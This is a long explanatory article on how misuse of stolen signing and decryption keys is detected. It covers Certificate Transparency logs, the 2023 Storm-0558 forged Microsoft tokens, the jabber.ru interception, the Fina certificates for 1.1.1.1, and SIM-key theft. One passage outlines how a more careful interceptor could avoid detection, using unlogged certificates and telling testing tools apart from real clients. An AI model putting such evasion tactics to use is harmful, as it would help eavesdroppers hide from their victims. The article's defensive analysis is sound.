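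The victim's software also has to enforce the rules. Browsers do, but Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) notes that most programs for looking up internet addresses securely do not, though they use the same kind of certificate. Chrome stops enforcing CT if it has not received a new list of logs for 70 days. It also applies the rule only to CAs it trusts by default, so an attacker who can install another CA on the victim's computer can avoid the logs, as well as pinning.

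Lastly, somebody has to watch the logs for forged certificates. Several monitors are open to the public, including the search site crt.sh and Cloudflare's alert service. An owner still has to sign up for alerts, read them and recognise a certificate that it didn't order. Even Cloudflare overlooked unauthorised certificates for one of its own addresses.

### From a day's delay to a minute

RFC 6962 let a log sign a timestamp at once and publish the entry later, by convention within 24 hours. CAs did not have to wait, but a forger had up to a day in which browsers would accept a certificate that monitors could not yet see. Operators also sometimes missed the deadline. Cloudflare's logs had a long outage in November 2023 when their data centre lost power.

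The old logs had also become expensive to run. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013, according to its head (Aas, 2025, *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*). Its old logs cost nearly a million dollars a year, mainly because they kept everything in large databases. Monitors trying to read a whole log could overload it, and when operators limited reading speed to prevent this, monitors took longer to find forgeries.

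In 2023, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda proposed a newer design, the static log, which changes the order of events. A static log holds each submission briefly, adds it to the tree with other recent submissions, and only then returns the timestamp. In Cloudflare's version, this typically takes one or two seconds. The timestamp includes the entry's position in the log, which makes it easier to check later that the entry is there. The log publishes its contents as ordinary files of 256 entries or hashes each. These files never change once full, so operators can store and copy them cheaply and monitors can download them quickly.

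Chrome and Apple allow static logs to delay publication by at most one minute. The design encourages operators to have no delay, but DeBlasio (2025) explained in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs* that an entry can be in the tree slightly before everyone can retrieve it, for example because copies take time to spread.

Chrome began accepting timestamps from static logs in March 2025, at first only if the certificate also had at least one timestamp from an older log. This condition gave monitors time to adapt their software, since a monitor that couldn't read the new format would have missed any certificate that appeared only in static logs. That November, *Discussion* (DeBlasio, 2025) proposed dropping the condition, and Chrome's current rules no longer contain it. Let's Encrypt scheduled its older logs to stop taking entries on 30 November 2025 and to shut down on 28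 February 2026.

A forger may still be able to avoid the faster deadline. Chrome accepts timestamps from both kinds of log equally, and an older log may still take 24 hours to publish. If enough older logs remained in service, a forger could choose two from different operators, though this would delay exposure only if both were slow to publish.

Chrome has also tightened its rules for CAs. Previously a CA could issue a certificate without logging it, and Chrome would refuse to accept it. Since 15 June 2026, the policy that Chrome (2026) published in February has required CAs to place every precertificate in at least one recognised log before issuing the certificate itself. DigiCert (2026) began logging all its public website certificates, including test certificates, two weeks before that date, and its customers can no longer opt out. The rule exposes more of CAs' mistakes, including those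 in certificates for software that doesn't check timestamps. It doesn't restrain a thief with a copied key, who isn't bound by a CA's obligations.

### Building the log into the certificate

Engineers are redesigning certificates because quantum computers may eventually break the signatures that websites use today. The replacement signatures are much larger. One widely favoured method, ML-DSA-44, takes 2,420 bytes per signature, compared with 64 for a common current method. With ML-DSA-44, a server would have to send 7,260 bytes for a CA's signature and two signed timestamps each time a browser set up a connection.

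Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Merkle Tree Certificates*, a draft standard that the IETF is developing, propose to reduce this by making the log part of the certificate. At present a CA signs a certificate and then submits it to logs that are often run by other organisations. Under the draft, the CA keeps its own log and issues a certificate by adding an entry to it:

1. The CA checks the application, adds an entry to its log and signs the updated tree or part of it.
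2. Other organisations, called cosigners, check that the CA has only added to the log and not altered earlier entries. They add their own signatures, and some also keep a public copy.
3. The CA puts together a certificate from the website's details, an inclusion proof and the signatures.
4. The browser uses the proof to calculate the head of the tree, or of the part that the CA signed, and checks that the CA and enough trusted cosigners have signed it.

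Up-to-date browsers can use a shorter version. They download recent tree heads in the background, so the server sends only the website's details and an inclusion proof, without a signature from the CA or cosigners. Let's Encrypt puts the proof at 736 bytes, according to the Taiwanese news site iThome's *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構*. That is enough for 23 hashes of 32 bytes each, which cover about eight million certificates.

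Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) states that with this design "it is impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree". A thief with the CA's key could still build a private tree, sign it and produce a valid inclusion proof for a forgery, but the browser would reject the forgery because it lacked the cosigners' signatures, much as it now rejects a certificate without timestamps. The guarantee holds only if the cosigners are honest, so their number matters. *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Apple's policy of September 2026 calls for three cosignatures and limits certificates to seven days. The short lifetime would also limit how long a forger could use an undetected forgery.

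Chrome and Cloudflare have been testing Merkle Tree Certificates on real connections, with a conventional certificate behind each new one as a safeguard. Google plans to start introducing public Merkle Tree Certificates in the first quarter of 2027 and to admit more CAs in the third. Zorz (2026) reported in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare is setting up its own CA and also aims to start issuing the certificates in the first quarter. On 3 December 2026, after the US National Security Agency issued a warning about cryptographic algorithms, Let's Encrypt said it was speeding up its work on the certificates and hoped to make them generally available in early February. The date also depends on browsers and others, according to Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026).

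### Login tokens are outside the system

CT covers the certificates that websites present to browsers, but not login tokens. A thief who forges a token with an identity provider's signing key doesn't need a timestamp from a public log, because the service that receives the token doesn't check for one. Publishing tokens would also compromise privacy, because a token identifies a person's account and the service they are logging in to, whereas a certificate names a website that is usually public already. Without a public log of tokens, account owners can't search for forgeries, and any trace of a forged token is likely to be in the private records of the service that accepted it.

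## How were the forged Microsoft tokens of 2023 noticed?

In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login tokens and read the email of senior US officials and others. The US State Department spotted unusual access to its mailboxes in a log that it paid extra for, and reported this to Microsoft. Microsoft took another ten days to work out that the tokens were forged, and it has not established how or when the hackers got the key.

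Microsoft called the group that forged the tokens Storm-0558, and renamed it Antique Typhoon in August 2024. The fullest account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private security experts, interviewed 20 organisations. The review describes the group as affiliated with the Chinese government. Google linked the group to Operation Aurora, a 2009 hacking campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, in which the intruders also tried to find out how companies manage their login keys.

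The group broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US Ambassador to China Nicholas Burns and Congressman Don Bacon. The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

### A consumer key that opened government mailboxes

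Microsoft has one identity system for consumers, such as people with Hotmail addresses, and another for enterprise customers, meaning companies and governments. Each system has its own signing keys, and services should reject any token for an enterprise account that was signed with a consumer key. Storm-0558 had a consumer key that Microsoft created in 2016.

Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021. Companies normally rotate signing keys, meaning they replace them regularly, so that a stolen key soon stops working. Microsoft had automated rotation for enterprise keys but still rotated consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After a manual rotation contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, it stopped rotating consumer keys. It also had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active, so in 2023 its services still accepted tokens signed with the 2016 key.

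The key alone should have opened only consumer mailboxes. It also opened enterprise ones because of a flaw in how the mail system checked tokens. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how the flaw arose:

1. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing the public keys of both systems in one place, for the benefit of applications that served both kinds of customer.
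2. Its documentation told developers to check which keys were valid for which accounts. However, the software library it gave them checked only that the signature was mathematically valid.
3. In 2022, the developers of Microsoft's mail system switched to the shared list. They assumed that the library made both checks and did not add the missing one.
4. From then on, the mail system accepted a token for a government mailbox even if a consumer key had signed it.

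The missing check would have rejected a valid signature from the wrong key, as Chrome's pinning does. Without that check, anyone with the stolen key could open essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

According to Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023), the group presented a forged token to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of Microsoft's email program, and received an access token for Exchange Online. A second flaw let the group renew that access token by presenting the old one. Its scripts then downloaded messages, attachments and lists of folders, often through proxy servers that hid where the requests came from.

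### The State Department's alert

Exchange Online can create a record called MailItemsAccessed each time someone opens items in a mailbox, whatever program they use. In 2023, only customers who paid for a premium product could see these records. The State Department had that product as part of G5, an expensive licence for government agencies.

The log was so large that few organisations studied it closely. The State Department's security staff had been dealing with odd mailbox access for three years and used the log to build their own alerts. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, they listed every application that accessed the department's mailboxes, worked out how each one normally behaved, and wrote rules to flag anything unusual. They called one of these rules "Big Yellow Taxi".

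On 15 June 2023, the staff detected anomalies in access to the mail systems. The next day, an analyst saw several alerts from the Big Yellow Taxi rule. The activity could have been normal, and the rule had raised false alarms before. The staff rated the event as moderate but investigated it and contacted Microsoft the same day.

They worked through the holiday weekend and by 19 June had found that an intruder had accessed six accounts. Some belonged to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing, which suggested what the intruder was after. The department later identified seven more accounts, one by examining a server that the intruder had used.

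The rule flagged mailbox access by an unfamiliar application. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), an advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, explains that MailItemsAccessed records include identifiers for the application involved. The suspicious records identified an application that did not normally open mailbox items at the affected agency. Suppose employees always read their mail in Outlook or a phone app, and the log shows another program opening an ambassador's messages. The account is genuine and the login looks valid, but the program is unusual. Neither CISA nor the Board published the identifier or the exact conditions that triggered the rule.

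### How visible was the intrusion?

CISA and the FBI knew of no other log that would have revealed the intrusion. CISA also tested whether the hackers could have downloaded email without being recorded in this one. It didn't have the stolen key, so it generated similar tokens by legitimate means and used them to download email the way it thought the hackers had. A later examination of the hackers' tools confirmed that the reconstruction was accurate except for the forgery. CISA concluded that the hackers could not have avoided creating MailItemsAccessed records.

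This is good evidence that reading mail with a forged token leaves a trace on the relying party's systems, but weaker evidence that someone will notice. CISA's finding covers only the existence of the records, not the unusual identifier in them. It is unclear from the official accounts whether the group could have posed as an application that the State Department used every day. If it could, the department would have had the same records but might not have received an alert.

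The Cyber Safety Review Board found that few, if any, of the other victims had bought the premium logging, so most did not have the records. The Commerce Department learned of the intrusion from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the detailed log for the department, but could not supply earlier records because it had never collected them. Microsoft at first told the department that the hackers had accessed its data on 21 June, but other logs later showed they had done so by 6 June. British victims did not have the premium logging either, which made it hard for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to verify what Microsoft told it.

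Most victims therefore depended on Microsoft to identify them, and Microsoft could do that only once it knew what to look for. Some victims ignored its warnings because the messages looked like spam. Microsoft emailed Congressman Bacon telling him to change his password. He suspected fraud and changed it without using the link, but learned only later, from the FBI, that someone had been in his account.

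The group may also have made itself harder to notice by choosing its targets carefully. The stolen key could have let it into other Microsoft services and some run by other companies, but Microsoft found no evidence that the group used it on anything but email. Microsoft told the Board that the group seemed to weigh the information it wanted against the chance of detection. This fits with RAND's point that each use of forged credentials adds some risk.

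### From odd access to forged tokens

The State Department's log showed that an unfamiliar application had opened its mail, but not that the application had used a forged token. Microsoft at first assumed that the intruder was stealing genuine tokens, most probably with malware on customers' devices. On Microsoft's initial advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, particularly those running Apple's iOS, but the devices did not help explain the intrusion.

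Microsoft then traced the mailbox access back to the key. Its analysts first found that the intruder was using credentials that Exchange Online normally derives from a token issued by the enterprise identity system. They searched that system's logs for the original tokens and found none. Since Microsoft apparently hadn't issued the tokens, the analysts considered whether someone had forged them with a stolen enterprise key. Further analysis showed that the signatures came from the consumer key.

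By 26 June, ten days after the State Department's report, Microsoft knew that someone else was issuing tokens with one of its keys, that the key should already have been retired, and that consumer tokens were opening enterprise mailboxes. Its staff investigated through the night, and the next day the company gave the incident its highest urgency rating.

The group's use of the wrong key also helped Microsoft find the other victims. None of Microsoft's own systems signed enterprise tokens with a consumer key, so investigators could search for that combination and see every request the group had made that way. If the group had stolen a current enterprise key, its forgeries would have had the same kind of signature as millions of genuine tokens. Investigators would then have had to identify them mainly by the lack of any record that Microsoft had issued them.

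After Microsoft revoked the key, its identity system no longer signed anything with it, so any new token bearing the key's signature had to be a forgery. The group kept trying to use the key after it stopped working, and those failed attempts helped Microsoft work out how far the intrusion had spread.

### Matching tokens presented against tokens issued

The comparison that exposed the forgeries can be turned into a routine test. An identity provider keeps a record of every token it issues, and a service checks each token it receives against those records. The Cyber Safety Review Board calls tokens that work this way "stateful". The test has four steps:

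1. When a user logs in, the identity provider gives the new token a unique identifier and stores it in a database with details such as the account and expiry time.
2. The user's software presents the token to a service.
3. The service verifies the signature, then looks up the identifier and compares the details.
4. If the database has no matching entry, the service refuses the token and raises an alarm.

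A thief with a copy of the signing key can produce a valid signature in the third step but can't add an entry to the provider's database. To get past both checks, the thief would also have to break into the database or copy the details of a genuine token closely enough. DigiNotar applied the same principle in 2011 by checking certificates against its own records, first internally and later when replying to OCSP queries.

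Services don't always check tokens against a record of those issued, partly because signatures were meant to make this unnecessary. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains that a server can verify a signed token on its own, so the identity provider doesn't have to share a constantly changing list of good tokens with every server. Such a list could also leak. A service that requires each token to match a record loses some of this convenience and must be able to reach the database. A provider can instead compare the records afterwards, as Microsoft's analysts did, but then a thief may read the mail before anyone finds the mismatch.

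After Operation Aurora, Google reworked its identity system to use stateful tokens as far as possible. It shortened the lifetime of the remaining tokens, which a service could check without a database. The Board listed this approach among several that would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion. At least one large cloud provider already used each of them.

The Board noted that stateful checking isn't possible for other companies' services that rely on a cloud provider's logins. The security company Wiz concluded in its own review that the stolen key could sign tokens for many kinds of application beyond Microsoft's email. A forger could avoid the lookup by targeting one of those other companies' services. Stateful checking also accepts a genuine token that a thief has stolen from a user, because the provider did issue it. Other methods deal with that theft, such as tying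 a token to one session so that it doesn't work elsewhere.

The Board also described a simpler way to detect forged tokens, in which the provider hides proprietary data in the tokens it issues. A forger who doesn't know about the data will leave it out, and the provider can look for tokens without it. The Board warned that an attacker might discover and copy the hidden data, so a provider can't rely on this method alone. It also wanted providers to show customers which tokens came from the same login. In 2023, customers' logs did not show this connection, and even the State Department could not trace the suspicious access to a login or establish that there had been none.

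### When the access began and ended

Microsoft dated the first access to email to 15 May 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have started earlier, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days. The State Department noticed the anomalies 30 days after 16 May, so Microsoft's date may reflect how far back the surviving logs went. The access is therefore said to have lasted "at least six weeks". Microsoft first saw one of the proxy servers the group used on 9 March, but that doesn't prove the group was already reading email then.

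The published dates for the end also conflict. The Board writes that Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June, two days before it realised that anyone was misusing it. Microsoft gives a later sequence:

| Date in 2023 | Cyber Safety Review Board | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June | Microsoft invalidates the stolen key | No action listed |
| 26 June | Microsoft discovers the misuse of the key | Outlook Web Access stops renewing tokens in the way the group had exploited |
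| 27 June | Microsoft believes it has found the technique and clears stored data to invalidate credentials derived from the key | Outlook Web Access starts blocking tokens signed with the key |
| 29 June | No action listed | Microsoft finishes replacing the key |
| 3 July | Microsoft's countermeasures are complete | Microsoft blocks the key for affected consumer accounts, so older forged tokens stop working |

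The Board's report cites two sources for 24 June. One is anonymous, and the other is Microsoft's analysis, which doesn't give that date for any countermeasure. The report also says twice that the group turned to phishing almost immediately after Microsoft shut it out, once in connection with 24 June and once with 27 June, so the Board seems to have dated the same event in two ways. Microsoft could have retired the key on 24 June for an unrelated reason, since its retirement was more than two years overdue, but neither account mentions this. Microsoft's dates are more plausible, and they mean that the group could still use the key against enterprise mailboxes for up to 11 days after the State Department's report.

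### Nobody has found the theft

Once Microsoft knew that the key had been stolen, it drew up 46 hypotheses about how, ranging from an insider copying the key when Microsoft created it to an attacker breaking the cryptography with a quantum computer. Nine months later, separate teams were still trying to prove how the theft had happened, to show that it could not happen the same way again, and to show that Microsoft would now detect it.

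In September 2023, Microsoft announced what it considered the most probable explanation of how the key was stolen. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory (a crash dump) that mistakenly included the key. Staff moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging. Storm-0558 later compromised the account of an engineer who had access to that network. Microsoft had not kept its logs long enough to confirm that the group copied the key.

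Microsoft soon realised that it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about it. In the correction, Microsoft still favoured the explanation that operational errors had let the key leave the protected system and that the group had found it through the engineer's account. The Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when the group obtained the key, and saw no specific evidence linking the 2021 break-in to the theft.

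If the group took the key in 2021, it had the key for about two years before anyone else knew. Microsoft learned of the theft only because the group used the key and a customer noticed the result. Microsoft's own monitoring had raised no alarm about the copying or the forged tokens.

### What changed in logging

In its advisory of 12 July 2023, CISA recommended that organisations switch on the premium log that the State Department had used. Most of them would have had to pay for it, and members of Congress criticised Microsoft for charging. CIO Dive reports that the company said that month it would offer the enhanced logging free.

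In its 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board asked all cloud providers to go further and record any access to customers' business data, including access by the provider's own staff. It wanted customers to be able to see these records at no extra charge, and providers to keep them for at least six months by default. The Board accepted that many customers would still need outside help to analyse the records. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it had both the log and people who had spent years learning what normal access looked like, and free logging does not provide such people.

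The Board also recommended that providers log all access to systems that hold signing keys, analyse the logs continuously, and keep them while a key is active and for at least two years after it expires. If Microsoft had done this for the 2016 key, investigators would still have had its access records from 2021. They might have been able to confirm or rule out a theft that year, although logs that covered only the signing system could have missed access to a copy of the key in a misplaced crash dump.

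### What changed in token signing

Microsoft fixed the flaw in the mail system in 2023 and updated its libraries to check automatically whether a key is valid for the type of account. In September 2024 it announced that it had changed how it handles the keys for both identity systems. According to TechTarget, it was now generating, storing and automatically rotating them in hardware security modules. The Board had criticised the lack of automatic rotation for consumer keys in particular.

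In April 2025, Microsoft said it had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which are designed to protect data even while a program is using it. SecurityWeek reported that by then a single hardened software kit checked 90% of the identity tokens for Microsoft's own applications. Using one kit for most services makes a team less likely to leave out a check, as the mail developers did in 2022.

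These changes make it harder to steal a key and limit how long a stolen one is useful, but they don't by themselves reveal a forgery. A hardware module also can't check whether a signing request is legitimate, as the DigiNotar break-in showed. The objectives of Microsoft's security programme include stateful token validation, which is meant to detect forged tokens, and dividing signing keys more finely, so that each one covers fewer accounts or services.

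The US government has begun to turn lessons from the forgeries into guidance for the whole industry. An executive order of January 2025 told NIST to write guidelines on how cloud providers should manage access tokens and keys, and a second order that June kept the instruction. NIST released the first public draft, *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), in December and took comments until 30 January 2026. Galluzzo told Fierce Network (*Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era*) that organisations should above all protect their signing keys and destroy those no longer in use. He added that a compromised key makes it "much, much more challenging to both detect attacks and deal with those attacks", because a thief can use it to make forged tokens look legitimate.

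## When does the misuse of a stolen key go unnoticed?

The forgeries at Comodo, DigiNotar and Microsoft are well documented because somebody noticed them, so they are a poor guide to how often misuse stays hidden. Two later cases came closer to staying hidden. Someone used forged certificates to intercept a Russian chat service for up to six months, and a Croatian CA issued certificates for one of Cloudflare's addresses over a period of 18 months. Anyone could have found these certificates in the public logs, but the owners of the names and addresses in them didn't look or didn't get an alert. Neither case is known to have involved a stolen CA key, but a thief with such a key could exploit the same gaps. Misuse of a stolen decryption key is even harder to notice, because the thief can read recorded messages without showing anything to anyone.

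### Jabber.ru's expired certificate

On 16 October 2023, the administrator of jabber.ru, the largest Russian service for the open chat standard XMPP, connected to it and saw a message that its certificate had expired, although every certificate on the server was up to date. The administrator and several helpers found that the server was sending a valid certificate, but users were receiving a different one, with a different private key, that had never been on the server (ValdikSS, 2023, *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode*).

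Somebody was carrying out a man-in-the-middle attack inside the networks of Hetzner and Linode, the companies that hosted the service in Germany. The attacker intercepted every connection to one of the server's ports, the numbered channels that programs connect through, and could read messages, download users' contact lists and any unencrypted history on the server, and send messages in their names. An outside scanner had recorded one of the forged certificates in use on 21 July, which confirms about 90 days of interception. The interception may have begun as early as 18 April, the date of the first forged certificate.

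Let's Encrypt had issued the interceptor six certificates, each valid for 90 days. Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls the domain, but an interceptor who controls all the traffic to a server can pass that check as easily as the owner can. On 13 October the interceptor renewed the certificate for xmpp.ru, the service's other domain, but let the jabber.ru certificate expire three days later. If the interceptor had renewed both, the administrator would have seen no warning.

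All six certificates appeared in the CT logs, the first of them three months before the earliest confirmed interception. ValdikSS pointed out that a monitoring service could have emailed the administrator about them from the first day. Jabber.ru had also not switched on channel binding, which ties a user's login to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a login relayed through an interceptor fails.

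The attack had also left traces in the network. Tests from outside reached the intercepted port on a Linode server in 13 steps and another port on the same server in 14, which suggested that a separate machine was answering in the server's place. The Hetzner server's log recorded a 19-second loss of network connection on 18 July, around the time the interceptor obtained two of the certificates. Nobody had reason to look for any of this until the certificate expired.

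ValdikSS thinks that the German police probably ordered the two companies to set up the interception, and that a break-in at both is much less likely. Nobody has confirmed either explanation. The Record's *Alleged covert wiretap on Russian messaging service blown by expired TLS certificate* reports that the companies and Germany's domestic intelligence agency had not replied to its questions by publication.

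### What a more careful interceptor could have done

*Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident*, by the engineer who wrote a standard on certificate issuance (RFC 8657), calls the interceptor "slapdash" and describes how a more competent one would have worked. Browsers require proof that a certificate is in the public logs, but most other programs don't, probably including most chat programs. Some CAs would sell an unlogged certificate on request, so an interceptor could have bought one and used it against jabber.ru's users without leaving any public record.

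The same interceptor could also have evaded a suspicious administrator's checks. Programs differ in small details of how they set up an encrypted connection, such as the order in which they list their options, so an interceptor can often tell a testing tool from a real chat program and let the test through to the genuine server. It could even limit interception to a few chosen people. The article therefore recommends testing with a real chat program through Tor, which hides where the connection comes from, but says that even this method isn't reliable.

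Participants in the Let's Encrypt forum thread *Presumed gov MitM discovered due to expired LE certs* were more optimistic. One argued that a single program that checks for log timestamps could flag an unlogged certificate if it came across one. Another said that crawlers such as Google's submit the certificates they find to the logs. Either could expose someone who intercepts everybody's connections, as jabber.ru's interceptor did on one port, but is much less likely to expose someone who intercepts only three people's.

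Chrome's logging rule for CAs has since made unlogged certificates harder to buy, but a thief with a copied CA key could sign one privately and present it only to chat programs that don't check for timestamps. The forged certificate would not appear in the logs or the CA's records. Only the victims could discover it, and their software would already have accepted it.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

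Even Cloudflare, which sells the kind of monitoring service that Jabber.ru's administrator lacked, missed certificates issued for 1.1.1.1, one of its own addresses. Millions of devices use the public Cloudflare service at that address to look up the internet addresses of websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without asking Cloudflare. Fina revoked five of them within 33 minutes. The other seven stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months.

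Outsiders found the certificates. Someone posted about a suspicious one on the discussion site Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare then received two reports, possibly from the same person, through its programme for reporting security flaws, and staff misjudged both. It began to investigate on 3 September, after *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), posted to a public mailing list, listed three certificates that were still valid.

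Cloudflare named three failures in its monitoring:

- Its system did not send alerts about certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1, as opposed to names.
- It had not built good enough filters, and it manages so many names that staff could not review every new certificate by hand.
- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not switched them on for all its domains.

The first is an ordinary software fault, but the other two result from the company's size. The more certificates an organisation orders for itself, the harder it is to spot a forged one among the log entries. The US State Department had the same problem with its mailbox logs.

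Fina said that the certificates were for internal testing, that an employee had entered the address by mistake, and that it had destroyed the private keys. Cloudflare couldn't verify this and looked for signs of an attack. To impersonate 1.1.1.1, an attacker would have needed one of the private keys, victims whose software trusted Fina, and a way to intercept their connections. Microsoft's list of trusted CAs included Fina, but Apple's, Android's, Mozilla's and Chrome's didn't. Cloudflare studied past routing announcements, the messages networks exchange to work out where to send traffic, and found no sign that anyone had diverted traffic for the address.

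Cloudflare could not rule out an attacker positioned between a user and the service. It wrote that such an attack is "likely to be invisible to us", because the interceptor answers the victim's device and nothing unusual may appear on Cloudflare's servers. Cloudflare had nothing comparable to the OCSP queries that revealed the scale of the DigiNotar attack. It has found no sign of misuse, but it would expect to find none even if somebody had used the certificates this way.

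Cloudflare also called the discovery lucky, because most address-lookup programs would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had not logged them. Fina's first explanation seemed to treat publishing the certificates as part of the mistake, but Cloudflare pointed out that this was the only thing Fina had done properly.

Fina's own checks would not have found the unauthorised certificates. In Fina's incident report, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, Perincic explains that staff regularly examined a sample of customers' certificates but, by oversight, never included test certificates. The report's total is 13 unauthorised certificates because an outsider had noticed one more, for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle. Others soon found certificates with further faults, such as spaces in website names. Fina also acknowledged that it did not log one specialised type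 of certificate, used in payment services, so nobody searching the logs could have checked the 33 that were then valid.

### Keys that decrypt

A thief with a signing key can pose as its owner, while a thief with a decryption key can read messages addressed to the owner, including old ones the thief recorded before the theft. Some keys do both. For many years, a website's private key often both proved the site's identity and protected its visitors' traffic.

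The small RSA key from the earlier signing example (public part 33 and 3, private part 7) shows how. To send private data, a browser first picks a secret number, say 5, from which both sides will derive the session key. It cubes 5, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 26. The server raises 26 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 5. An eavesdropper who records the session sees the 26 but can't do much with it. But if the eavesdropper steals the 7 a year later, the same calculation gives 5, which is enough to derive the session key and decrypt the recording.

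The thief does all this on a private computer, so no browser receives a forged certificate, no CA gets a query, and no log gets a new entry. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the development of internet standards, warned in a draft on countermeasures that the most common methods for securing websites at the time were vulnerable in this way.

According to *RFC 7624* (Barnes, 2015), a large-scale eavesdropper who steals a long-lived key may need to contact the victim's systems only once, while one who needs a new key for every session has to keep coming back, which gives the victim more chances to notice. The RFC adds that an eavesdropper who interferes with connections is much easier to observe than one who only listens. For example, an improperly issued certificate can turn up in the Certificate Transparency (CT) logs.

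The eavesdropper still risks being detected while collecting the encrypted traffic. A network operator might notice, for example, that a tapped fibre-optic cable is losing more light than before. That would be evidence of the tap but not of the stolen key, because the operator would have no way of telling whether the eavesdropper could read the traffic.

### The SIM card keys

British and American intelligence agencies appear to have stolen keys for this purpose. The Intercept (2015), citing documents from the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, reported that they broke into the network of Gemalto, then the world's largest maker of SIM cards, in 2010 and 2011. Each SIM card contains a secret key, and the phone company keeps a copy. The phone and the network use this key to authenticate each other and to derive the keys that encrypt calls and messages.

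The agencies also searched the emails of employees at SIM makers and phone companies for files of keys sent between the two. In one two-week trial, they collected 85,000 keys by searching six email addresses. With a SIM's key and a recording of the radio signal, they could decrypt a conversation, even one recorded before they got the key, without leaving a trace on the phone company's network.

Gemalto learned of the operation from journalists about four years afterwards. Its security team at first found no trace of a break-in. The company later said the operation "probably happened", based on sophisticated attacks it had detected in 2010 and 2011 without knowing what the intruders were after. But it said the intruders had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen keys on a massive scale. The dispute about scale is hard to settle from outside because decrypting calls leaves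 no trace that a phone company could count.

Gemalto also said that stolen keys would have exposed only 2G networks and that 3G and 4G were not vulnerable to this type of attack, according to IAPP's *Gemalto shares findings of NSA GCHQ hacking investigation*. If Gemalto meant stolen SIM keys in general, *RFC 9678* contradicts it. In the basic login method used since 3G, the phone and network compute their session keys from the SIM's key and a random number. *RFC 9678* warns that a thief with the SIM's key could decrypt even 5G traffic, recorded or future, unless the network adds a further protection. Gemalto may have meant only the particular files that the agencies were trying to intercept.

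### How forward secrecy changes the thief's position

The further protection is forward secrecy, which means using fresh, temporary keys for each session and destroying them afterwards, so that stealing the long-term key doesn't unlock past sessions. The usual method is a Diffie–Hellman exchange. With small numbers, it works like this:

1. The phone and the network agree openly on two numbers, 23 and 5.
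2. The phone picks a temporary secret, 4. It raises 5 to the fourth power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 4.
3. The network picks its own temporary secret, 7. It raises 5 to the seventh power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17.
4. The phone raises 17 to the fourth power and the network raises 4 to the seventh. After dividing by 23, both have a remainder of 8, which they use to make the session key.
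5. When the session ends, both delete their temporary secrets and the session key.

An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 4 and 17, but not the 8. Nobody has published a practical way to calculate the 8 from the other numbers when they are as large as in real systems. The long-term key is now used to prove who is taking part. Stealing it doesn't help the thief calculate the 8, either from an old recording or by listening to a new session.

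A thief with the long-term key has to join new sessions to read them. The thief intercepts the connection as it starts, uses the stolen key to pose as the network to the phone and as the phone to the network, and carries out a separate exchange with each. Both sides then encrypt their messages to the thief, who reads them and passes them on. Arkko and colleagues note that this takes far more resources than listening and is easier to detect, particularly at scale. For each victim, the thief must be on the path between the phone and the network from the start of every session and stay there.

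This is the main defence against silent use of a stolen key, and many systems now require it, including the current Wi-Fi security standard, the messaging protocol Signal and the remote-login protocol SSH. In mobile networks, the extension that Arkko and colleagues describe is optional. If a phone or network doesn't support it, the operator can carry on without it. A thief who has the key and is positioned between the phone and the network can make each believe that the other doesn't support it.

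Forward secrecy also fails if someone can later solve the key exchange. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the shared secret from an old recording. Someone with the recording and the stolen SIM key could then read the session, again without presenting anything to anyone. Nobody knows when such a computer will exist, but an eavesdropper can keep recordings for a long time.

Even a thief who has to mount an active attack may go unnoticed, as jabber.ru's users found. CT is useful against someone who needs a new certificate, but a thief who steals a website's own private key can present the site's genuine certificate, which the owner has already logged and which also passes pinning. The traces would then be in the network, such as a changed route, or in a login that fails because of channel binding.

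### Does a thief who uses a key rarely stay hidden?

A simple model helps to show how the number of uses affects the chance of discovery. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that each time a thief presents a forgery, there is a probability p that someone notices. The probability that nobody notices is 1 − p for one presentation and (1 − p)ⁿ for n presentations. So:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

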